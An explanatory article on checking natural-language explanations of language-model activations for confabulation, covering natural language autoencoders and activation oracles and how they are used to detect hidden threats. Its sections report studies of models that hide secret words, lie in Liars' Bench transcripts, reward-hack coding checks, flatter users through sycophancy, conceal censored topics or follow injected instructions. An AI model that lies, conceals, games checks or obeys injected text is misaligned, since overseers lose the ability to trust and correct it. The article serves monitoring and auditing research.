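# Auditing natural-language explanations of a model's activations for confabulation

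## What activation explanations are and what it means to check them

An activation explanation is a short passage of plain English that describes a language model's internal state at one moment while it processes text. A second language model writes the passage from a list of numbers representing that state, without seeing the text the first model was processing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used a system of this kind to test new models before release. The passages read well but contain many false statements, and a reader cannot tell which statements are false by looking at the numbers.

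Auditors want such tools because a model's activations can carry information that the model never writes down. The main example in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is a model's suspicion that it is undergoing a safety test. Visible reasoning, the text a model writes before answering, is also becoming a weaker guide. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, and that newer models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

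### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model given the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here we can count each of the eight words as one token. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts every vector, mixing in information from earlier in the sentence. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that several of the audits use, has 28 layers, so it produces 224 activations for this sentence, each containing 3,584 numbers.

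Information in these models flows only from left to right. The activation at "state" cannot reflect "Dallas", which comes later in the sentence, but the activation at "is" can reflect the whole sentence. The fair comparison for an explanation is therefore the source text, meaning all the text up to the position the activation came from.

The source text here never mentions Texas. A model that writes "Austin" has presumably worked out Texas as an intermediate step, and there is good evidence that one model does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 this question. An internal component associated with Texas became active before the answer. When the experimenters suppressed that component and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An auditor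 would like an explanation to reveal content like this, which the model has computed but the text does not contain.

Two older tools extract information from activations without producing prose, and auditors now use both to check natural-language explanations. One is the probe, a simple classifier that is usually linear. To build a probe for Texas, a researcher collects activations from sentences that are about Texas and sentences that aren't, then fits a weight to each number in the activation vector so that the weighted sum is high for the first group and low for the second. Each probe tests for a single property, which the researcher has to choose in advance.

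A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes no question as input. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and approximates any given activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, so the features have no labels at first. A person or a model then looks at the inputs on which a feature is most active and writes a short label for it. Šekrst and Geld stress that this last step is weak, because a label can predict well when a feature becomes active and still name only something that tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to. For example, a feature labeled "Texas" might respond to the American South. SAE labels are useful as a reference, but they contain errors of their own.

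### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time. An NLA involves three copies of one language model. The target model, which is the one under study, stays frozen. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

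The target model reads the Dallas sentence, and the researchers save the activation at "is" from a single layer, which for the Claude models is about two-thirds of the way through the network. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that does not include the Dallas sentence. The prompt tells it to act as a meticulous AI researcher and describe the content of a vector. The researchers replace the embedding of a placeholder token in the prompt with the saved activation, rescaled to a fixed length. The verbalizer then generates text as any language model does, producing four or five short paragraphs, under 500 tokens in total.

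The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that supplied the activation. It takes the explanation, wrapped in its own fixed prompt, and computes an activation at the prompt's last token. This activation comes from processing a description of the Dallas sentence, so it differs from one produced by processing the sentence itself. A learned affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a constant vector) produces the reconstruction by moving this activation into the region where activations from the sentence itself lie.

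Training tries to make the reconstruction land close to the original. With $h$ for the activation, $z$ for the explanation, $AV$ for the verbalizer and $AR$ for the reconstructor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

or in words, the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, averaged over many activations and over the explanations that the verbalizer might write for each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length one. In the open models they released, the reconstruction has length one too, so the squared distance equals two minus twice the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and only direction matters.

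A raw distance is hard to interpret, so researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, and the denominator is the error from predicting that average for every input. If that error is 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. An FVE of 0 means the explanations give no improvement over predicting the average, and an FVE of 1 means perfect recovery.

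Training starts with a supervised stage, the warm start. It is needed because a verbalizer that is just a copy of the target model writes nonsense, having never been trained on a mid-network activation in place of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut ordinary texts off at random points, saved the activation at the last token of each, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize each text up to the cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This stage alone gives an FVE of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

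Claude's instructions for those summaries were to name the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words, and to focus on what such a model must be "thinking about" rather than retell the text. For a passage on Korean history that broke off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Claude wrote that the truncated name required completion and that a formal historical chronicle was under way. But Claude had only the text, so its remarks about internal processing were educated guesses, and the verbalizer learned its style from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this step introduces unknown biases. Because the warm start taught the verbalizer to write phrases that sound like reports from inside the model, that phrasing should carry little weight as evidence.

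The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. For the open models, the verbalizer writes a group of explanations for the same activation. Each earns the reward

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2$$

and training shifts the verbalizer toward the explanations that did better than the rest of their group. On the same batch, the reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step toward the original activations. No summaries are necessary any more. FVE climbs slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs that the paper evaluates. The cost is considerable: for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors.

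The verbalizer's objective also includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the verbalizer's next-word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. This keeps the text close to the fluent English of the summaries.

None of these terms rewards truth. The reward compares two vectors and the penalty compares two ways of writing, so nothing in the reinforcement-learning stage checks a claim against the source text or the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the loss does not even require $z$ to be readable. In some of their early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while FVE kept rising. Training might still produce true explanations if a true description is the easiest one to rebuild an activation from, but that is a hypothesis that only a check external to training can test.

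### How an activation oracle differs

An activation oracle answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt with the layer number, one or more placeholder tokens and a question in ordinary English, such as whether the sentiment is positive. They do not swap the activation in for an embedding. After an early layer of the oracle they add it to whatever vector already stands at the placeholder, rescaled to match:

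$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $v$ is the activation under study and $h$ is the oracle's own vector at that position. Replacing the vector outright had made the activations grow too large during training.

The larger difference is in the training data, about a million examples for which Karvonen and colleagues knew the right answer. Some come from conversations in which a hidden instruction gives the assistant a personality, such as a pirate's, and the oracle must answer questions about the assistant's tone or constraints. Others recast seven existing classification datasets as yes-or-no questions. In the rest, the oracle must predict between one and twenty tokens that came just before or just after the activation. Examples of this last kind can be made from any text, so the supply is unlimited.

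Training penalizes an oracle for wrong answers, whereas reinforcement learning does not penalize a verbalizer for a false claim in itself. But the oracle's training covers only questions that researchers could answer for themselves. Auditors want to ask it other questions, such as which secret word a model has learned to hint at but never say, so it has to generalise beyond its training. Karvonen and colleagues report that it frequently guesses wrong on these questions, and that it often answers even at low confidence because it was never trained to express doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the question itself provides clues. An oracle asked whether the model represents the user as Russian can build a plausible answer from the wording alone. A verbalizer has no such cue, which is a fair reason to give more weight to a theme it raises unprompted.

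### What a claim can be about

In this invented example, a verbalizer describes the activation at "is" in the Dallas sentence, and its explanation contains five claims.

| Claim | What it is about | What can settle it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text concerns a state capital | Source text | Reading the text | Supported |
| The text mentions Dallas | Source text | Reading the text | Supported |
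| The text mentions Houston | Source text | Reading the text | False |
| The activation encodes Texas | Activation | A probe, SAE features, an intervention | Supported by a probe |
| The model finds the state first, then its capital | Processing | An intervention on the model | Not yet tested |

The division follows *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), which separates facts about the input, facts that the activation itself determines, and facts about the whole computation, including what the model plans or intends.

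Claims about the source text are the easy ones to check. Anyone with the text can do it, and a judge (a separate language model with fixed instructions) can check thousands of them. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) have a judge split each explanation into small claims and label each one supported, contradicted or unsupported. The judge backs every "supported" or "contradicted" label with an exact quotation from the source text.

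For claims about the activation, Denamganaï offers a strict definition: the activation settles a claim if the claim holds in every run of the model that would have produced that same activation. By this definition, the activation may not settle a claim that the text supports. For example, by the time the model reaches "is", the activation may no longer record whether the sentence said "containing" or "that contains". A verbalizer that got this detail right would have done so by luck, even though a judge with the text would mark the claim as supported. The activation can also encode something the text doesn't state, as may be the case with Texas. Probes and SAE features are the natural references for checking claims about the activation, but a linear probe can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the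 model uses it. The cleanest references are facts that an experimenter has set, for example by training a piece of knowledge into the model.

Claims about processing or intent are the hardest to check, and reading the source text can't settle them. The experiment that replaced Texas with California provides the right sort of evidence, because it changed an internal state and the answer changed with it. A model organism trained to have a known hidden goal also provides this sort of evidence. Neither is usually enough to check a claim that the model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they have no ground truth for that claim, since nobody can observe the belief directly.

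Auditors care most about claims concerning a model's processing and intent, but these are the hardest to check, and most of the available error rates cover claims about the source text. Lek and colleagues note that their source-support scores do not assess how well an explanation describes internal computation. Text-level error rates don't show whether a verbalizer that invents details of the text also invents details of the model's reasoning. Denamganaï, who tested only text-level claims, points out that accuracy about processing could be better or worse.

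### Confabulation, hit rate and coverage

A confabulation is a fluent claim that the chosen reference contradicts or does not support. The word comes from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it for false memories that some patients with brain damage sincerely believe. Using the word here does not imply that the verbalizer intends to deceive, is sincere, or has inner experience.

In the invented example, Houston is a typical confabulation because it fits the theme. Anthropic gives a real case that fits less well. For a rhyming couplet about a carrot, an NLA explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. The definition also covers claims that might be true but that the text doesn't support. If the explanation had said that the writer was preparing for a geography exam, a judge should label the claim unsupported, because the Dallas sentence neither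 confirms it nor rules it out. Some audits count unsupported claims together with contradictions and others count them separately, which can change the error rate considerably.

The hit rate is the share of claims that the reference supports. It means little without its denominator, because the five claims in this one explanation can give three different rates. If the source text is the only reference and every claim counts, two of five are hits, or 40%. If only the claims about the source text count, two of three are hits, or 67%. If we add the probe as a reference and leave out the one claim that nobody has tested, three of four are hits, or 75%.

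Coverage is the share of the activation's known contents that the explanation mentions. Suppose earlier experiments have established eight features of the activation at "is": the topic of state capitals, Dallas, Texas, Austin as the likely next word, the English language, the present tense, a singular subject, and a sentence still missing its ending. The explanation mentions only the first three, so its coverage is three out of eight, or 37.5%.

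An explanation can score well on hit rate and badly on coverage, or the reverse. An explanation consisting only of the claim that the text is in English would have a hit rate of 100% and a coverage of one in eight. A verbalizer that made forty guesses might mention all eight features but be right only 20% of the time. Denamganaï makes the first problem precise by measuring how informative a claim is, using the negative logarithm of the share of all activations for which the claim is true. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so the share is one and the claim carries zero information, although any judge would have to mark it as correct.

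Coverage is also much harder to measure than hit rate, because researchers can count the claims in an explanation but have no complete list of what an activation encodes. The denominator for coverage can therefore include only content that they have planted in the activation or found by other means.

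## Choosing positions: 4.7 million explanations of attacked and deceptive transcripts

A hit rate applies only to the activations the auditor chose to explain, and explaining every activation usually takes too much compute. The verbalizers released for open models generate about 130 tokens per activation, and the Claude verbalizer generates about 500. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. At that length, full coverage would require about 1.3 million generated tokens from a verbalizer for an open model and about 5 million from the Claude verbalizer.

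Auditors have therefore picked positions by convention. One convention is to use only the last position before the model's answer, which suits a maths problem that the model has to solve without writing out any steps. *Eliciting Hidden Knowledge from Monitors with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bowkis and Africa, 2026) used eight evenly spaced positions to look for reward hacking, in which a coding agent passes an automatic check without doing the task. Bowkis and Africa had a second model, the monitor, read each agent's transcript, and then explained the monitor's activations. Most of these explanations described only the local text format, such as command-line output. For one task, they were nearly the same for a run that cheated and an honest run. Choosing positions by attention weight did not help. The activation at the token where the monitor answered a follow-up question, such as whether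 the agent had cheated, was at least as useful as the eight from the transcript.

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated an explanation at every position of thousands of transcripts to learn which positions to choose when only a few can be explained. This produced 4,705,657 explanations, or roughly 600 million tokens.

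### The datasets and the judge

The study covers the four open models with released NLAs: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Two of its datasets, OpenPromptInjection and Tensor Trust, concern prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in text the model has to process, such as a film review, hoping the model will follow it instead of its original task.

The other two datasets concern concealment. Liars' Bench contains honest and lying transcripts that the audited models wrote, and it covers only the two largest models. The taboo models are copies of all four models, fine-tuned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without ever saying it. In total, there are fourteen combinations of dataset and model.

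A judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, received each explanation and a yes-or-no question about the threat, but not the transcript or the token. Torrielli and colleagues call an explanation "on-task" if the judge answered yes.

| Dataset | What the judge looked for in the explanation | On-task share of all positions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | An instruction embedded in the input data | 0.13 to 0.25 |
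| Taboo models | The secret word or something closely related | 0.16 to 0.30 |
| Liars' Bench | Lying, deception or concealment by the model | 0.010 and 0.023 |
| Tensor Trust | The model following an instruction from the input | 0.68 to 0.86 |

These shares are the base rates an auditor would get by choosing positions at random. The paper's text gives a range of 0.013 to 0.30 for the first three datasets, but its results list 0.010 for Gemma-3-27B on Liars' Bench.

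Tensor Trust has a high base rate because of the judge's question. Every prompt in that dataset tells the model to protect an access code, so the model is already following an instruction from its input, and the judge answers yes even when nobody has attacked it. On-task explanations were less common in transcripts where the attack had succeeded. The Tensor Trust figures are therefore weak evidence about finding attacks.

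On OpenPromptInjection, the label does track the attack. Within the user's message, the judge marked 22% to 34% of explanations inside the injected text as on-task, against 0.4% to 1.7% in the surrounding text. Comparing positions within one message matters because the judge also marked explanations as on-task at 28% to 47% of positions in the system message. The system message states the model's legitimate task, which is also an instruction.

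A similar caution applies to Liars' Bench. For Llama-3.3-70B, 85.5% of the on-task positions came from transcripts whose system prompt told the model to lie, and 67.5% were in a system message. An auditor could have learned of many of these cases by reading the prompt.

### How many random positions it takes

Suppose that 2% of positions give an on-task explanation, close to the Liars' Bench figure for Llama-3.3-70B. An auditor choosing at random will need 1/0.02 = 50 explanations on average to meet one. The average hides a good deal of bad luck, since the chance of at least one on-task explanation among $k$ random positions is

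$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - 0.02)^k$$

With 50 positions this is only 64%. Reaching 95% takes 149 positions, or about 19,000 generated tokens at 130 tokens each. The formula assumes independent draws, as if from a large pool of transcripts, but on-task positions cluster, and a given transcript may contain none.

At a base rate of 20%, five explanations are enough on average, and fourteen are enough 95% of the time. So it is worth estimating the base rate from a small random sample before building a method for choosing positions, as Torrielli and colleagues suggest.

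### Thirteen signals and a ranker based on chat structure

Torrielli and colleagues tested thirteen numbers that might predict which explanations would be on-task. All of them come from one ordinary pass of the audited model over the transcript, which takes far less compute than generating explanations.

Four measures describe the model's prediction of the next token. The simplest is surprisal, $-\log p_t(x_t)$, which is high when the model gave the actual token $x_t$ a low probability. Entropy is high when the model is unsure what comes next. The third measures how unevenly that uncertainty is distributed, and the fourth measures how much the latest token changed the prediction.

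Four more describe attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens. The first is the share of attention that goes to the supplied context. The second is the amount that has moved away from the first few tokens, where unused attention tends to go. The third is the disagreement among a layer's attention heads, the units that each weight the tokens separately. The fourth combines the first two.

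The last five describe the activation vector itself. Some measure its size or how far it has moved since the previous token. Others measure how much a few unusually large entries dominate it, for example

$$\text{dominant mass} = \frac{\sum_{k \in S} h_k^2}{\lVert h \rVert_2^2}$$

where $S$ is the set of entries whose typical size is more than ten times that of the median entry.

Torrielli and colleagues scored each signal by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen on-task position scores higher than a randomly chosen off-task one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5, and a signal at 0.3 is as useful as one at 0.7 once the auditor reverses it. After such reversals, the median across all signals and combinations was 0.584 and the best was 0.796. The best signal came from the activation family in eleven of the fourteen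 combinations and from the attention family in the other three.

These scores are modest, and the right direction for a signal depends on the threat. Low entropy pointed to on-task positions on OpenPromptInjection, but high entropy pointed to them for the taboo models. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that an injected command is fluent text that the model predicts easily, while a model withholding a word is uncertain at the point where the word would go. An auditor who does not yet know the threat wouldn't know which direction to use, and the wrong one is worse than choosing positions at random.

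The competing ranker is a logistic regression, a weighted sum of features turned into a probability. Its features describe only where a token is in the chat, and it uses no information from the model's computation. The features include the token's position in the transcript, whether it belongs to a system message, a user message, a reply or the formatting markers between them, and its position within that part. This structure ranker had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations. In the other two, both on Tensor Trust, the best single signal was ahead by less than 0.02.

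Pairs of signals ranked positions better than single signals did, but worse than the structure ranker. Across the ten combinations outside Tensor Trust, with a budget of eight explanations per transcript, 49% of the structure ranker's choices were on-task, compared with 39% for the selected pairs and 19% for random choice. With a budget of one, the best single signals never chose an on-task position in seven of the ten combinations, often because the signal was most extreme at the first token.

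### What 5% of the positions can find

In the main budget test, an audit succeeds on a transcript if it finds at least one on-task explanation. Torrielli and colleagues divided the success rate from explaining 5% of positions by the rate from explaining all of them. The structure ranker kept 99.5% of the full success rate on OpenPromptInjection, 95.8% on the taboo models and 100% on Tensor Trust. It kept 81.3% on Liars' Bench. They attribute this lower figure to evidence of deception being spread over the whole conversation.

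Random choice kept 76.1% on OpenPromptInjection, 59.4% on the taboo models and 100% on Tensor Trust. The ranker therefore improved on random choice only on the first two, and its perfect score on Tensor Trust reflects the base rate. The transcripts are also short, so 5% of positions gives roughly four explanations for a typical taboo transcript, which has about 75 positions, and seven for a typical OpenPromptInjection transcript. When Torrielli and colleagues required three on-task explanations, the ranker's figures fell to 78.5% on OpenPromptInjection and 56.8% on the taboo models. This drop matters for auditors who want to see a claim recur across neighbouring tokens before trusting it.

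The ranker takes little compute to use but a lot to train, because a judge must first label the explanations it learns from. The training labels covered four-fifths of the transcripts, or about 89,000 explanations for Qwen2.5-7B on OpenPromptInjection. A smaller labelled sample might be enough, since the ranker has few features. Torrielli and colleagues point out that each dataset puts its threat in a fixed part of the conversation, which is a more serious concern. A ranker that has learned where one benchmark puts its attacks may not find an attack in the middle of a long agent transcript. They did not test long agent transcripts or other layers.

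### Secret words that the text does not contain

The taboo models provide the study's best evidence that explanations can contain more than the source text. A common objection to verbalizers, called text inversion, is that the verbalizer may recover the nearby text from the activation and work out its answer from that text, without reading anything else about the model's state. Text inversion could explain good performance on OpenPromptInjection, since the attack is in the text.

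Torrielli and colleagues compared the three taboo versions of each base model at positions where the text was identical: the user's message and the formatting markers. None of the prompts contained any of the three secret words. Each model's own secret word appeared in the explanations at 12% to 25% of these positions. Either of the other two words appeared at no more than 2.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and at less than 0.4% for the other three base models. Text inversion can't explain this result, because a verbalizer that relied only on the text would give the same explanations for all three versions. The difference must come from how fine-tuning changed the activations.

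This also shows that a verbalizer can work on a fine-tuned copy of the model it was trained for. The verbalizers were trained without the adapters that taught the models their secrets, and were not retrained afterwards.

The low rate of wrong words may be partly due to the choice of moon, ship and snow. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested twenty secret words per base model. They gave the verbalizer the difference between the fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's at the same position. Most words appeared mainly for the model that concealed them, but "book", and to a lesser extent "song", appeared often for all the models. An auditor who took "book" in an explanation for the secret would often be wrong. A mismatched control, which counts how often a word appears for models that conceal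 something else, therefore has to be run separately for each word.

The two studies also disagree about which positions are most informative. In the taboo data, the signal pair that Torrielli and colleagues selected ranked the formatting markers just before the reply above the rest of the input for three of the four models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found those markers the least informative part of the prompt, and recovered secret words most often from positions before the user's message. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used activation differences and neutral prompts, whereas Torrielli and colleagues used ordinary activations and prompts that asked for the secret. Either difference in method might explain the disagreement, so how useful a position is may depend on the set-up.

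### Finding a threat and estimating an error rate

An on-task explanation can be false, because the judge had no transcript and would accept a confabulated attack as readily as a real one. For the taboo models, the on-task label is close to a correctness check, because 88% to 93% of on-task explanations contained the actual secret word. The rest of the explanation could still be wrong. At one position in a prompt that only asked for the secret word, the explanation for the "moon" version of Gemma-3-12B named the right secret but described a quiz listing moon trivia that was not in the source text.

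An auditor also can't estimate a general error rate from positions chosen to find a threat. Suppose a transcript has 200 positions, 20 of them inside an injected instruction, with the same number of claims at every position. If 30% of claims are false inside the instruction and 60% are false elsewhere, the true error rate is (20 × 30% + 180 × 60%)/200, or 57%. A good ranker that picks ten positions might choose eight inside the instruction and two outside, and the auditor would then measure (8 × 30% + 2 × 60%)/10, or 36%. If explanations were less accurate inside the instruction than elsewhere, the auditor would overestimate the error rate instead.

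Reweighting can't fix this when the ranker always takes the highest-scoring positions, because the others had no chance of selection. An auditor who wants both answers needs two samples, one chosen by the ranker and one drawn at random from all positions. Random draws can easily miss a short, revealing passage, but they give a fair estimate of how common something is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such draws, 50 response tokens per transcript, to look for evaluation awareness. Pooling activations over many positions reduces the number of explanations needed, but the error rate then describes the pooled vectors and is weak evidence about single tokens.

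## Activation oracles: does the answer come from the activation?

The taboo models allowed a clean test because the text was the same for every version and only the fine-tuning differed. Most evaluations of verbalizers and oracles have no such control. A correct answer may reflect the audited model's internal state, or it may come from source text the oracle has recovered, the oracle's general knowledge, or the wording of the question. An auditor who already has the transcript gains very little unless the answer reflects the internal state.

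### What a model can answer from the text alone

The simplest control is to withhold the activation and supply only the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026; first version September 2025) applied this control to two verbalizers that came before activation oracles. It defines privileged information as information an auditor can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

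One of the verbalizers, Patchscopes, needs no training. It inserts a single activation into an unmodified copy of the model, once at each layer, and is scored as correct if any of the resulting outputs contains the right answer. The other, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), is the direct predecessor of the activation oracle. It trains the verbalizer to answer questions and gives it the activations from every token position at one layer.

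The standard task was to complete a simple fact, such as the currency of the United States, from one of six categories. An answer counted if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. For the control, the same language model received the input text and the question, but no activation.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64% | 68% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

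LIT tied with the text-only control overall on Llama, but it was significantly better at naming an athlete's sport (84% against 76%) and significantly worse at naming a dish's country (45% against 58%). The tie therefore doesn't prove that LIT ignored the activations. Still, a benchmark on which a model does equally well without activations can't show that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the text.

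Li and colleagues then tested whether text inversion was feasible. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They applied it to activations from layer 15 and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the imperfect reconstructions. Llama's accuracy averaged 64% over the six categories, the same as LIT's. So the activations preserve the text well enough for a verbalizer to match LIT's score by inversion, although the experiment doesn't show that LIT works this way.

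### Facts that only the audited model has learned

To separate the audited model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the audited model on biographies and interviews containing these facts and withheld the facts from the verbalizer. After this training, the facts were in the audited model's weights but not in the prompt.

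In the original dataset, PersonaQA, the attributes fit what one might guess from the name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time for Llama, compared with 36% for the text-only control. In PersonaQA-Shuffled, which breaks the link between names and attributes, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, where both names and attributes are made up, LIT and Patchscopes scored 0% on every attribute. LIT therefore seems to have reached 72% largely by guessing nationalities from names. When the verbalizer read activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original pairings better than the shuffled ones the model had learned.

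The reverse experiment gives stronger evidence. The verbalizer had learned the fantasy facts but the audited model had not, so a verbalizer that only reported the activation's content should have scored zero. LIT averaged 27% over the six attributes, compared with 24% when the audited model had also learned the facts. Some of the 27% may be lucky guesses among a small set of values, but even to guess correctly, the verbalizer had to name an invented food or country that the audited model had never encountered.

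The failures on shuffled and fantasy facts are weaker evidence, because the facts may not have been easy to find in the activations. On an extended fantasy dataset, a linear probe averaged only 25%. The study also used only models of about eight billion parameters, and its verbalizers had much narrower training than later oracles.

### What activation oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of the shuffled dataset to test oracles with broader training. The prompt contained only "My name is" and the persona's name. On open-ended questions, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained model and about 14% for the open models' oracles. It was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but broader training made no clear difference there. The open models being audited answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but were near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so their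 knowledge may have been too brittle for any method to read well.

The oracles did better on that work's main test, a set of four audits. In one, they named a taboo model's secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, the audited model followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal, and the oracles scored 59% against 52%. A third concerned a model's hidden assumption about the user's gender. In the fourth, the oracles received the difference between two models' activations and had to help identify what one model had been fine-tuned on, such as risky financial advice. They tied with a specialised method on that audit.

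The best oracles matched or beat every earlier internals-based method on all four audits, and matched or beat every other method of any kind on three. The rival methods used pipelines of up to four steps that researchers had tuned for each task, while the oracle needed one question. Karvonen and colleagues chose that question from two wordings. Text inversion can't account for the correct taboo words, but about four in five answers on that task were wrong.

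### Released oracles on safety-relevant tasks

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested the released oracles for Qwen3 on the kind of question an auditor would ask. They asked 77 questions about 33 reasoning transcripts in geometry, combinatorics, physics, logic and number theory. A judge, Claude Opus, labelled 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. Such answers commit to so little that they are hard to count as confabulations, so they would not lower a hit rate even though they would be useless to an auditor.

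The specific answers often had the right theme but the wrong object. In one transcript, the model was counting the ways to arrange plates, some of them identical, around a table. The oracle mentioned arrangements of letters and then the letters in "BANANA". That word is a textbook example for the same kind of formula, so the oracle probably picked up the type of mathematics and filled in the rest.

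In another example, the model had to answer arithmetic problems without writing any steps, and the oracle had to predict the result from activations taken before the answer began. The oracle repeatedly predicted "10" and "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8369.

This was one of three tasks on which text inversion could not help, and Jakkli and colleagues found the oracles at or near chance on all three. The other two were these:

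- **Sycophancy.** Qwen3-32B switched its answer to a two-option question when the user hinted at a preference, and its reasoning defended the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle had to tell these transcripts from ones without a hint. With activations from the whole reply, its AUROC was 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but on the same examples it had been fitted to, so that figure is probably too high.
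- **Missing information.** Some problems left out a fact the model needed, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. The researchers took 54 neutral phrases, like "That means we only need to", that occurred in reasoning about both complete and incomplete problems. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was.

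These tests are small, and in two of them nobody showed that the activations contained the arithmetic result or that the audited model had registered the missing fact. If that information was absent, the oracle could not have read it from the activations. Its confident answers of "10" and "12" would still be failures, because it should have reported that the information was missing.

The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, but much of this success was due to nearby text. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. That share fell to about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300 such moments, once the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text.

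They also edited the earlier reasoning to change the reason for the turn, while keeping the tokens at the turn itself identical. In one case, the model originally checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and in the edited version it checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the words "units digit" appeared in the text just before the activations it received. Across 15 edited transcripts, every correct update repeated a keyword from that position.

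A further case study shows an oracle drawing on its own knowledge. Qwen3 models refuse to discuss some topics censored in China, or lie about them. The oracle used to extract what they conceal is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it has the same knowledge. An ordinary copy of Qwen3 that received only the transcript did about as well as the oracle. On some prompts, the oracle revealed more when the researchers removed the activations, apparently because oracle training had loosened the censorship.

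Jakkli and colleagues did find some signal in narrower settings. When they shifted a model's activations slightly towards pirate speech, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text. The oracle also chose the right reason for a change of approach in 66% of 15 multiple-choice questions, against 47% for a language model that was given only the tokens at that point, a difference of about three answers. They regard the limitations as fixable and recommend that any future oracle be tested on tasks that control for text inversion and also run with no activations as standard checks.

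### Retrained oracles and AObench

In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen and Nanda, try to fix the vagueness and the hallucinations, working with Qwen3-8B. They attribute much of the vagueness to the question-answering data used to train earlier oracles. The questions were about prompt details that may not have been recoverable from the activations, so training on them rewards guessing.

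For the replacement data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split one of the audited model's reasoning transcripts in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Bauer and colleagues also switched the token-prediction training from web text to the model's own outputs, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength with which the activations enter the oracle.

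They measured the effect on AObench, a new suite of eleven tests. Several come from the earlier critiques, including the tests for missing information, the hidden number and sycophancy. One test supplies activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the answers differ. The overall score, adjusted so that chance performance is zero, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Using the new questions alone raised it to 0.310, and training on the model's own outputs alone raised it to 0.274.

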